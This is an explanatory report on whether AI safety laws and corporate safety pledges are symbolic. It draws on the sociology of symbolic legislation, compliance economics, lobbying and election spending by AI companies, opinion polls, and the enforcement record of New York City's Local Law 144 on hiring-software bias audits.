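# Symbolic AI safety laws and safety-washing: are the rules and pledges real?

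## What makes a law or a safety pledge symbolic?

A symbolic law satisfies a public demand for action but has little effect on the conduct it covers. The corporate counterpart is safety-washing, which means presenting an organisation or its products as safer, or more committed to safety, than its conduct supports. Both ideas matter to artificial intelligence because the field has acquired many rules in a short time. Governments have signed declarations on AI safety since 2023, and some legislatures have passed binding statutes, including the European Union's AI Act. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) have published safety frameworks, which are policies that list the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Do AI companies behave differently because of these declarations, statutes and frameworks?

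Every law carries some meaning beyond its text, so whether a law is symbolic is unlikely to have a yes-or-no answer. Fernández Blanco (2025), in *Symbolic Legislation, Efficacy, Effectiveness and Legislative Error*, treats symbolism as a matter of degree. In her view, the prohibition of genocide has great symbolic meaning and is also effective. Pedestrians in some cities ignore jaywalking bans, and those bans symbolize little, so they are merely useless. A law becomes predominantly symbolic when it has little effect but a good part of the community still values what it stands for.

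### Where the idea came from

The American political scientist Murray Edelman gave the idea its classic form in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He asked why the American public, having demanded antitrust and utility statutes from Congress, did not complain when the regulated industries often carried on much as before. His explanation was that the industries were organised and the public was not. A trade association wants something tangible, such as a rate or a licence, and has the staff to follow an agency's decisions for years. The general public has no such staff and knows little of the detail, but the statute reassures it that somebody is now in charge. On this account, a law's popularity helps to weaken it, because a reassured public stops pressing the agency to enforce it. Edelman argued from cases, so his book does not establish how often this happens.

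In 1948 the Norwegian parliament passed a law on the working conditions of domestic servants, which capped the working day at ten hours, including meals. To study the law's effects, the sociologist Vilhelm Aubert, with Torstein Eckhoff and Knut Sveri, went to 233 households in Oslo and interviewed 218 housewives and 221 maids. They published the results in 1952. The working day stayed within the limit in only about half of the cases, and a tenth of the maids worked twelve hours or more. Most of the housewives and maids did not know the law's details, though many had heard that it existed. When the interviewers asked what had caused the recent changes in maids' conditions, two per cent mentioned the law.

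That last figure is the one to remember. Somebody who looked only at hours might have credited the law with a fifty per cent success. But a household that does not know the rule can hardly be following it, and conditions were changing anyway. Aubert concluded that the law had done little for the maids and had nonetheless served a latent function, by putting the period's ideals of equality and social progress into solemn written form. (People are poor witnesses to the causes of social change, so the two per cent is suggestive rather than decisive.)

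John Meyer and Brian Rowan extended the argument from legislatures to organisations. Their 1977 article "Institutionalized Organizations" proposed that organisations adopt departments, policies and procedures partly because outsiders see these as signs of a properly run body, and this legitimacy brings money and support. But the approved structure may interfere with daily work. Organisations cope by decoupling the two, which doesn't require anyone to lie. They keep the official policy, staff do what the job requires, and managers avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap.

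Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, brought the two lines together in 1992 with a study of how American employers responded to civil rights law. The statutes banned discrimination but did not clearly define compliance, and enforcement was weak. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Some of them also changed how they hired and promoted. Where employers' practices stayed the same, the result was symbolic compliance, the adoption of policies, offices or reports that look like obedience. Her later work found that judges came to treat the existence of these structures as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law, so the structures employers had invented gradually came to define what the law required. This matters for any AI statute that lets a developer write its own safety policy, because the developer then drafts the standard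 a court will use to judge it.

### Greenwashing and its descendants

A company greenwashes when it misleads people into thinking its products or practices are better for the environment than they are. The American environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined the word in a 1986 essay about hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake. Reusing towels does save water, so the notices were not exactly false. But it also saved the hotels laundry costs, and Westerveld complained that the notices suggested a commitment to the environment that the hotels did not otherwise show.

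In technology, the charge became known as ethics washing, which means offering ethical principles, boards or guidelines in place of binding rules or changed practice. The term spread in 2018 and 2019. The researcher Ben Wagner used it for companies that promoted ethics as an alternative to regulation, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied it to the European Union's AI ethics guidelines, which he had helped to write. The term safety-washing followed in 2022 on online forums about AI risk. People there suspected, for example, that a company would pick whatever notion of safety suited it, or would show off a safety team that had no power.

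"AI washing" is different from safety-washing. In its narrow sense, it means overstating how much AI a product uses, so the company may not have the technology it claims. A safety-washer usually has the technology but exaggerates how much care it takes. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds' 600% stock surge says a lot*, uses "AI washing" more broadly, for companies that oversell AI's benefits and gloss over its risks, but his main example fits the narrow sense well enough. Allbirds, a shoe company, announced a vague pivot to AI in April 2026, and its share price rose by 600%.

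### Four tests for a rule or a pledge

Four questions help separate a rule that works from one that only reassures people. Does the rule require firms to do something they were not already doing (duty)? Can anyone detect a breach (detection)? Does breaking the rule cost a firm more than obeying it (penalty)? Does the rule change what firms do or how much harm occurs (effect)?

If a legislature orders every frontier developer to publish a safety framework when all of them already do, they all meet the requirement on the first day without changing anything. Fernández Blanco borrows three useful terms for this from the legal theorist Pablo Navarro. In "correspondence", people happen to do what the rule prescribes. In "compliance", they also know about the rule, and in "fulfilment", they act because of it. A rule can therefore have total correspondence without affecting what anyone does.

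A rule that copies existing practice can still affect behavior. Fernández Blanco imagines a restaurant owner who normally refrains from smoking indoors out of regard for her customers and staff, but who is sometimes so tempted that only the ban stops her. A developer may be similarly tempted to drop a safety practice when a rival is about to launch first. The duty test should therefore compare what the rule requires with what firms would do over the coming years without it, which is much harder to know than what they do today.

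Violations go undetected when they happen where no outsider can see them, as in Oslo kitchens or a company's internal testing. Fernández Blanco includes laws that depend on facts nobody can prove, such as a hateful motive, among the ways legislators can obstruct their own rules. A duty to report dangerous test results has the same weakness if the developer alone holds the results and decides what counts as dangerous. An audit, a check by someone outside the responsible team, can help if the auditor gets real access.

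The penalty test has some simple mathematics behind it, in the tradition of the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment. Let c be the cost of obeying, p the chance that the authorities catch a breach, F the fine, and R the other losses that follow exposure, such as legal fees and lost contracts. A firm that disobeys saves c for certain and expects to lose p(F + R). If it cares only about money and is neutral about risk, it obeys when

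p(F + R) > c

Suppose a hypothetical developer must spend $8 million a year on required safety testing. The fine for skipping it is $1 million, exposure would cost another $15 million in lost business, and the regulator catches one breach in five. The expected loss from disobeying is 0.2 × (1 + 15) = $3.2 million, well under the cost of testing, so the firm skips it. Doubling the fine raises the expected loss to only $3.4 million. To make testing the cheaper option, the regulator would have to catch more than half of all breaches (8 ÷ 16 = 0.5) or, if it still caught only one in five, raise the fine above $25 million. If obeying also meant delaying a product launch worth $100 million, even certain detection would not deter the firm under the original fine, because it could lose at most $16 million.

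Dhanorkar makes the same argument in words about AI washing: the expected gains far exceed the expected penalties, so the practice will persist. He doesn't estimate any of these quantities, and p is very hard to observe because undetected breaches go uncounted. The condition also omits many of the reasons people obey. Schwitters (2016), in *How Law Matters*, argues that compliance seldom rests on fear or persuasion alone. A clear rule shows people what others are likely to do, and citizens enforce it on one another. The legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg likewise finds it too simple to see law only as a shield and an instrument in fields that need people's voluntary cooperation. The formula can include the loss of customers in R and a lower c when engineers wanted to run the tests anyway, but conviction and habit are harder to include. A rule that fails the penalty test is therefore likely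 to be weak, but some firms may still obey it.

A law or pledge can also be judged by its effects. In *The Social Working of Legal Rules*, Griffiths (2003) separates a rule's direct effects, the behaviour it causes, from its indirect effects, the social consequences of that behaviour. If a law makes a developer run a test it would otherwise have skipped, the test is a direct effect and any accident it prevents is an indirect one. Griffiths also counts avoidance as a direct effect. If a law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer might stay just below that threshold, and the law would then have changed conduct without making anybody safer. For rare catastrophes, the indirect effect is almost impossible to observe, because a year without a disaster is what one would expect with or without the law. Any assessment therefore has to rely mostly on evidence about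 conduct.

### Why a weak first year proves little

If a regulator issues no fines in its first year, firms may all be obeying the law, or the regulator may not be checking. We can't tell which from the number of fines alone. There are also other reasons to wait before judging a law symbolic. People may be slow to adopt the norm it expresses, an agency it creates may need time to hire staff and learn where to look, or legislators may tighten it later.

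Spain banned smoking in public places in steps. Fernández Blanco reports a 4.2% fall in heart attacks after the first law of 2006 and a further 3.1% fall in 2011, when the second law came into force. Before-and-after figures cannot rule out other causes, but anyone who assessed the ban in 2007 would have missed the second law. Even the Norwegian housemaid law was followed by a new Domestic Workers Act, in 1963. The government had appointed a committee in 1954, which stressed in its 1960 report the link between knowing the rules and keeping them.

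Patience can become an excuse for any weak law. Griffiths observes that people who believe in the aims of an apparently ineffective law often appeal to its "symbolic" effects. If they mean that behaviour will change in the long run, he replies, they are only saying in an obscure way that it is too early to tell whether the law works. That seems right, so it is reasonable to expect anyone who defends a weak law on the grounds that it needs time to explain how it will work and roughly when.

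Each route produces observable evidence. If a law is working as a norm, the managers and engineers it covers should know what it requires, insurers, customers and employees should start to invoke it, and conduct should change even without fines. If an agency is developing, its budget and technical staff should grow, and it should demand documents and open investigations before it wins any cases. If the law is being tightened, legislators should keep to its review date and pass amendments that close known loopholes. A symbolic law shows little of this once public attention has moved on. The best evidence would come from comparing the firms a law covers with similar firms it does not. If both groups behave alike, and the law has not also changed how the uncovered firms behave, it is probably having no effect.

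Declarations and voluntary commitments (public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them) have no fines to count. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that AI governance now has far too many of them. One survey had found 84 documents of AI ethics principles by 2019. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and 88 countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi Declaration in 2026, with more summits in between. Floridi compares the result to monetary inflation. Each new declaration announces urgency, but no enforcement follows, so companies and officials learn to discount the next one. The wider public, meanwhile, assumes from all the activity that someone is overseeing the problem. Campaigners don't make that mistake, but they spend their limited time on drafting panels, and governments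 can answer demands for binding law by pointing to the process under way. Floridi calls this the governance illusion, which he says can leave people worse off than no governance at all.

He does not condemn soft law (non-binding norms) as such. Some of it is "iterative" and leads towards binding rules, as decades of data-protection guidelines led to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The rest is "substitutive" and takes the place of binding rules. Floridi offers four signs that a text is iterative:

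- it has a sunset clause or a review mechanism;
- it presents itself as preparation for a binding instrument, with a timeline;
- it gives specific responsibilities to identifiable actors;
- it sets up some monitoring or reporting.

A text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, but having all four doesn't guarantee that a text will have any effect. He considers the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts substitutive, and thinks that only the OECD's AI principles, among the prominent instruments, arguably pass.

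The checklist is useful, but the claim of net harm is much less secure. Floridi says his argument would fail if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely, but he answers that possibility with structural reasons rather than a count of cases. His closest empirical support is the legal scholar Oona Hathaway's finding that ratifying human rights treaties can be associated with worse human rights records, which he admits is contested. Europe's AI Act also drew on earlier ethics principles, including some whose development Floridi led, so at least some nonbinding principles did turn into law.

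### Intent and effect

Scholars disagree about whether a symbolic law must be deceptive. *Symbolic Legislation Under Judicial Control*, a chapter in *Rational Lawmaking under Review*, makes deception part of the definition: such laws have stated purposes that they cannot achieve and other purposes that stay hidden. Fernández Blanco rejects this, and her argument is stronger. Legislators do not announce that they hope people will ignore a law, and clumsy drafting looks much the same as sabotage. Executive agencies and courts also reshape a statute after it leaves parliament, so no legislator fully controls whether it works. Her main point is that a law passed in earnest can become symbolic later, when the policy behind it fails but people still value what it represents. Conversely, a government might pass a law for show, and a determined regulator might find real powers in it ten years later.

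Explaining why politicians might prefer a law that changes little therefore requires evidence about their motives, but applying the four tests does not. Companies should be judged the same way. Telling safety work apart from branding requires its own methods, but the definition of safety-washing compares claims with conduct and does not require anyone to lie. A company can employ a sincere safety team and advertise it truthfully, yet give it no power to delay a launch. If the advertising leads people to think the team can stop a dangerous product, the company is safety-washing, even if everyone on the team means well.

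## Why would a government pass a safety law that changes little?

Politicians rarely admit that they wanted a weak law, so political scientists tend to ask what a legislator gains or loses from each version of a bill, and then check whether real laws fit those incentives. Several explanations can be true of the same bill, though some have much better evidence in AI policy than others.

### Credit, position and blame

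In *Congress* (2004, first edition 1974), Mayhew assumes that members of the US Congress want above all to win re-election. A member can claim credit by convincing voters that she personally made something good happen, such as a new bridge. She can also take a position by saying what voters want to hear, which doesn't require her to make anything happen.

The two motives lead to different AI bills. A member who only wants to take a position can introduce a very strict bill with no prospect of passing, since nobody will measure its effects. In September 2026, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on superintelligent AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bill, which would bar the release of such systems and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. The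 sponsors may be sincere, but they lose little if the bill dies. A member who wants to claim credit for a law by the next election needs it to be signed, and so has reason to trade strictness for votes. The resulting law will probably have an ambitious title and operative sections that require little, and the easiest duties to include are the ones firms already perform.

Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters notice losses more than gains of the same size. A legislator can be blamed for voting against AI regulation if a disaster follows, or for voting for it if jobs or a technological lead then go to China. A weak law partly protects her from both kinds of blame. Weaver's theory predicts laws that set up a commission, leave the hard definitions to an agency, or take effect after the next election, so that somebody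 else is responsible when things go wrong.

Some conduct in AI policy fits this pattern. When Reuters asked about the president's handling of AI in October 2026, a White House official pointed to a new task force, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. A week earlier, six technology companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at a White House meeting. In The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations said the meeting seemed to show a government listening to concerns while still believing that regulation inhibits innovation. But a task force can also be a first step towards action, and it remains an inference that the White House wanted to avoid blame or claim credit.

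### Why a few firms can outweigh a large public

Murray Edelman had noticed that regulated industries were organised and the public was not. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained this difference by what each member of a group has at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five developers $50 million a year and give each of 250 million adults a benefit worth $2. The rule is worth having, because the public would gain $500 million and the firms would lose $250 million. But each firm would pay millions to stop it, and hardly any citizens would give up an afternoon to defend it, especially since they would get their $2 whether or not they helped.

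Laws that burden a few companies to protect the public do pass. James Q. Wilson, who classified regulation by who bears the burden and who benefits, called this "entrepreneurial politics" because it needs somebody to rouse the public, as Ralph Nader did over car safety in the 1960s. A scandal is therefore likely to produce a strict-sounding law, and the weakening that Edelman described is likely to come later, once the campaigners have moved on.

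Lobbying can also dilute a law before it passes. If so, each draft should have higher thresholds, more exemptions and smaller fines than the last. This mechanism has the most direct evidence in AI policy. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and foundations, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Interviewees described companies' attempts to widen the open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act and to raise its computation threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced. In California, legislators softened SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, before the governor vetoed it in 2024.

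Companies influence regulation through more than private meetings. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel, compared with 13 for advocacy and 9 for information management. A company can set the agenda by persuading officials to think of regulation as a way to lose a race with China. It can also publish its own safety policy, which then becomes the natural template for a statute. One former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, because they would avoid new compliance costs while their competitors had to catch up. Such a law would fail the duty test for the largest firms but still cost smaller ones money. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a less calculating route, in which policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the people who have it, many of whom work for the dominant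 technology companies.

People often call all of this regulatory capture, but Wei and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as an outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This excludes bad laws that industry didn't influence, as well as lobbying that fails or does some good. Most of their interviewees did not think US AI policy was captured at that point. They worried mainly that capture would bring weak rules or none. The better-known version of the theory, in which big firms seek strict rules to keep newcomers out, came up in only three interviews. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, also concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades.

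We can't learn from seventeen interviews how often any of this succeeds. The counts record which channels experts considered important, and the researchers found some of those experts through referrals or because they were easy to reach. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture in news coverage, but a list of techniques doesn't show how often they work either. To show that lobbying weakened a law, we have to know what the law would have looked like without the lobbying.

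### What the companies spent

Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $2.11 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives $2.15 million for Nvidia and $1.53 million for OpenAI that quarter, and each figure was a record for the company. The three filings add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. By the watchdog's count, the three companies have spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026.

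These are still modest sums for such large companies (Meta spent $5.1 million in one quarter of 2023). Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that lobbying filings don't show which side a company took on a bill, or whether it got its way. Companies sometimes lose, and Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) notes that AI firms had already failed to persuade Congress to stop the states from regulating AI.

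Campaign money is much larger. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal rules in place of state ones, raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms, while Public First, which supports stricter rules, says it spent more than $63 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million Public First Action had raised by then.

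This is odd under Olson's theory, since a company that the rules would bind is paying for much of the campaign in favour of them. Some of the election money plainly supports regulation. When Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told journalists in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation, he was talking about lobbying.

The spending also had mixed results. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him. He lost 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Leading the Future's candidates won at least 41 of 48 congressional races, but many held safe seats. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17.

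Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project argues, in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, that the network wanted to frighten lawmakers out of sponsoring AI bills at all. If that worked, some bills were never written, and counting the network's wins would miss that effect. In at least one case, its spending didn't prevent support for regulation. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. Still, the US Senate's voting rules favour those who want less legislation. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes, so an industry with 41 senators on its side can block a bill or demand concessions for letting it pass.

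### Vague wording and missing money

Legislators who disagree can still vote for the same law if its wording is vague enough. In a 2002 article, the law professors Joseph Grundfest and Adam Pritchard described this happening with a 1995 law on securities lawsuits. The law required investors to plead facts that supported a "strong inference" of fraud, but Congress didn't define how strong the inference had to be, so each side could hope that the courts would read the phrase its way.

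AI laws may also be vague for an innocent reason, which is that the technology changes too fast for precise rules. If so, the technical standards should be loose, but the duties, deadlines and fines should be clear. If the vagueness was needed to win a majority, the wording should be loose wherever the parties disagreed, including on who decides that a developer has broken the law. Anyone can check a statute for these patterns, but the bargaining behind it usually happens in private, so the claim that AI laws are vague because of political compromise is mostly an inference.

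A legislature can also create a duty without funding its enforcement. This is easy in the US Congress because one law authorises spending and a separate appropriations law provides the money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised far more for the National Science Foundation than Congress later appropriated. An AI law that followed this pattern would require many reports to an agency but provide no money for staff to read them. The agency would then be less likely to catch a breach, even though the fine set out in the law stayed the same.

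Grantmakers at a foundation told Wei and colleagues that technology companies had sometimes broken existing rules for about ten years because enforcers didn't understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act. The example was racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook. In another interview, an academic said that some government roles have no funding or depend on outside money, which companies can provide. An unfunded law may therefore give the regulated firms a say in who staffs the regulator. Both comments are about technology policy in general, and neither shows that legislators underfund AI regulators on purpose.

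### Do voters reward the appearance of action?

All these theories assume that the public is reassured or inattentive. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults thought the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower development (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). But the word "maintain" implies that such rules already exist, so a respondent could agree while believing that the problem was already being dealt with.

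In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Some 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Asked to choose between safe and responsible development and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. That choice is a bit artificial, because people want both. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most said the US must develop AI faster than China, yet respondents generally preferred to slow down, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

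A CNBC survey came closest to testing whether passing a law would be enough to satisfy voters. In it, 52% of registered voters said companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes relevant rules, and 32% said development should continue. The question, as UA.News reports it, includes no requirement for what the rules would have to achieve.

The exit polls of 3 November 2026 are good evidence that AI has become a salient issue, but rather poor evidence that voters want any particular law on frontier models. NBC's poll covered an issue that Crowell & Moring describe as AI and data centres, but Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, mention only data centres. The difference matters because many people dislike data centres for their noise and their effect on electricity bills. In that poll, 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote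 for Congress and 33% called it a "major" factor, which together make the widely quoted 56%. CBS also found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that they were not the most crucial issue. A broader CBS News analysis of the same exit polls (2026) treats the election as a verdict on the economy and President Trump.

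None of these polls can separate a law's passage from its results. Simas, Kistner and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness*, came closer with two experiments, although participants never learned whether a law had worked. In August 2022 they showed 1,000 people mock social media posts by invented state legislators. Posts that claimed an achievement earned better ratings than self-promotion or attacks on the other party. Posts that only stated a position also did well, and even improved the legislator's ratings for getting laws passed. The second experiment, with 1,380 people in July 2023, used more specific claims. For example, one invented legislator either said that the community's daycare needs could not be ignored or announced that the House had just passed his daycare bill. Legislators who claimed credit for a bill seemed more effective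 than those who only took a position, but the differences were small and mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for shared party loyalty.

Evidence from real politicians supports the cynical view less than the experiment does. Simas and colleagues compared members' messages with constituents' opinions from 2009 to 2022. Overall, members who claimed more credit were no more popular for it. Few people saw these claims, since the average Facebook post by a House member claiming credit for policy work got 229 views. Members who get more laws passed don't do better in general elections either. Appearing to act wins support in an experiment, where every participant has to see the claim, but wins very little elsewhere. A famous AI law would get more attention than a routine post, but the finding still weakens the idea that voters directly reward empty laws. Simas and colleagues suggest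 that the real audience may be donors, journalists and other politicians. An empty law is less likely to fool these groups, because some of them read the bill.

Voters may reward politicians even less for preventing a disaster than for other results. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about fifteen dollars in later damage. If voters treat AI safety the same way, legislators have little electoral reason to check that a safety law works, even if they gain nothing from a weak one.

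### When an empty law is a risk for its sponsors

Politicians should be more careful when an issue is salient to voters. According to course material from MIT OpenCourseWare, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes found in the 1960s that House members knew and followed their districts' views on civil rights, an issue voters understood and cared about, but looked elsewhere for guidance on foreign affairs. Opponents and journalists also have a reason to check whether a law does anything when the issue is salient.

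Texas Governor Greg Abbott, who had promoted the state as a centre of AI development, announced in 2026 that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that some permits were still going out. That scrutiny made the pause more real, because the state then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause existed "in name only", and she beat him in November. Republicans lost in many places that night, so the permits may not be why he lost.

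It helped that anyone could count the permits. A rival candidate can't count a developer's internal safety tests, so the sponsor of an empty law on frontier models runs a smaller risk until there is an accident. Even so, the public isn't easy to reassure. Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters over the six days ending on 5 October, just after the White House accord. In that poll, 57% thought the administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress, according to CNA. Without an earlier poll using the same question, we can't tell whether the accord changed anyone's mind.

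A weak law may also be the strongest one that could pass, in which case it is unfair to accuse its sponsors of acting only for appearances. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on the most advanced models, had sponsors from both parties before the election. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill after the election to add more incident reporting and new audit requirements, and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Public pressure seems to have strengthened the text. It may also have made the bill harder to pass, because Democrats will hold only 56 of the 60 Senate seats they need in the new Congress, and the president can veto any bill that passes.

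What sponsors do after a law passes can indicate whether it was a compromise or only meant to look like action. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in the House in November, and his agenda there includes independently verified safety standards with fines for violations. A politician who had only wanted credit for acting on AI would have less reason to return to the issue.

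## What happened to the first AI laws after they were passed?

New York City's Local Law 144, Colorado's AI Act and the European Union's AI Act were among the first binding laws on artificial intelligence. New York began enforcing its law in July 2023, so researchers and state auditors have had time to check its effects. Colorado's legislature replaced its act before the main duties applied, and the European Union has brought some of its rules into force and postponed others. New York's law covers hiring software, not frontier models, but it has by far the longest record, and its problems could recur under almost any AI law that relies on disclosure.

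### New York City's bias audits

Many large employers use software to score or screen job applicants, and this software can unintentionally put one sex or race at a disadvantage. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates such software, which it calls "automated employment decision tools". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and explains its requirements in a question-and-answer guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer may use one of these tools for a job at an office in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

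The bias audit itself is mostly arithmetic. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor works out what share of applicants the tool selected. Dividing that share by the share for the most successful group gives the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software puts 100 of the men and 66 of the women through to an interview. The men's selection rate is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.50 and the women's is 66 ÷ 150 = 0.44, so the women's impact ratio is 0.44 ÷ 0.50 = 0.88. Under federal agencies' four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so this employer would pass. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection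 rate.

But Local Law 144 doesn't require tools to pass the audit. An employer whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.3 could publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might well be breaking other laws against discrimination. The law's new duty is limited to measuring and disclosing. The city hoped that publicity would steer applicants away from biased tools and push employers towards fairer ones.

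Employers also have considerable control over whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two employers could buy the same software and only the one that relied on it more would need an audit, but outsiders can't see how much weight recruiters give a score.

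### Looking for the audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates in the autumn of 2023. The employers were drawn largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and students spent up to half an hour on each, searching as a motivated applicant might. The study recorded audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

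About 95% of these employers had no audit on their websites, but that doesn't show how many were breaking the law. Some may have been, but others may not use hiring software, may have decided that their software falls outside the definition, or may still be waiting for an auditor. Notices can also go out by email, where the students could not see them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them.

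Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8. But employers chose whether to publish, and they had a reason to hold back bad results, because a low ratio on a public website is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York had published a report with ratios below 0.8 and removed it before the students began their search. The employer did not reply when the researchers asked about it, and may have had an innocent reason, such as dropping the tool.

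A larger collection of audits shows less favorable results. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier finding less than it seems to, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if even one is low. All the low ratios came from comparing racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not from comparing men with women.

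Even a good ratio may be unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. The hypothetical employer might have had another 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the software rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 66 ÷ 200 = 0.33 and their impact ratio 0.66. If the software selected all 50, the rate would be 116 ÷ 200 = 0.58 and the ratio 1.16. The published ratio is 0.88, but the true one could be anything in between. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

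Some audits relied on data that did not come from the employer's own hiring. Auditors may use invented test data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one of them, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the audit could not show how the tool treats real people. Audits can also pool records from several employers that use the same software, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

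### The city's record as an enforcer

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began with what it called an "education-first approach" to Local Law 144. It told the city council that it had not received many complaints about the law and that it was not an expert in artificial intelligence. The low number of complaints could mean that few employers were breaking the law, but it could equally mean that applicants did not know software had rejected them or had not been told where to complain.

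In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. It concluded that the city had no effective system for enforcing the law. The Comptroller's staff had rung the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these calls went to the wrong place and never reached the department. One caller heard that she or he should take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They work for DCI Consulting, one of the busiest sellers of these bias audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for their business.)

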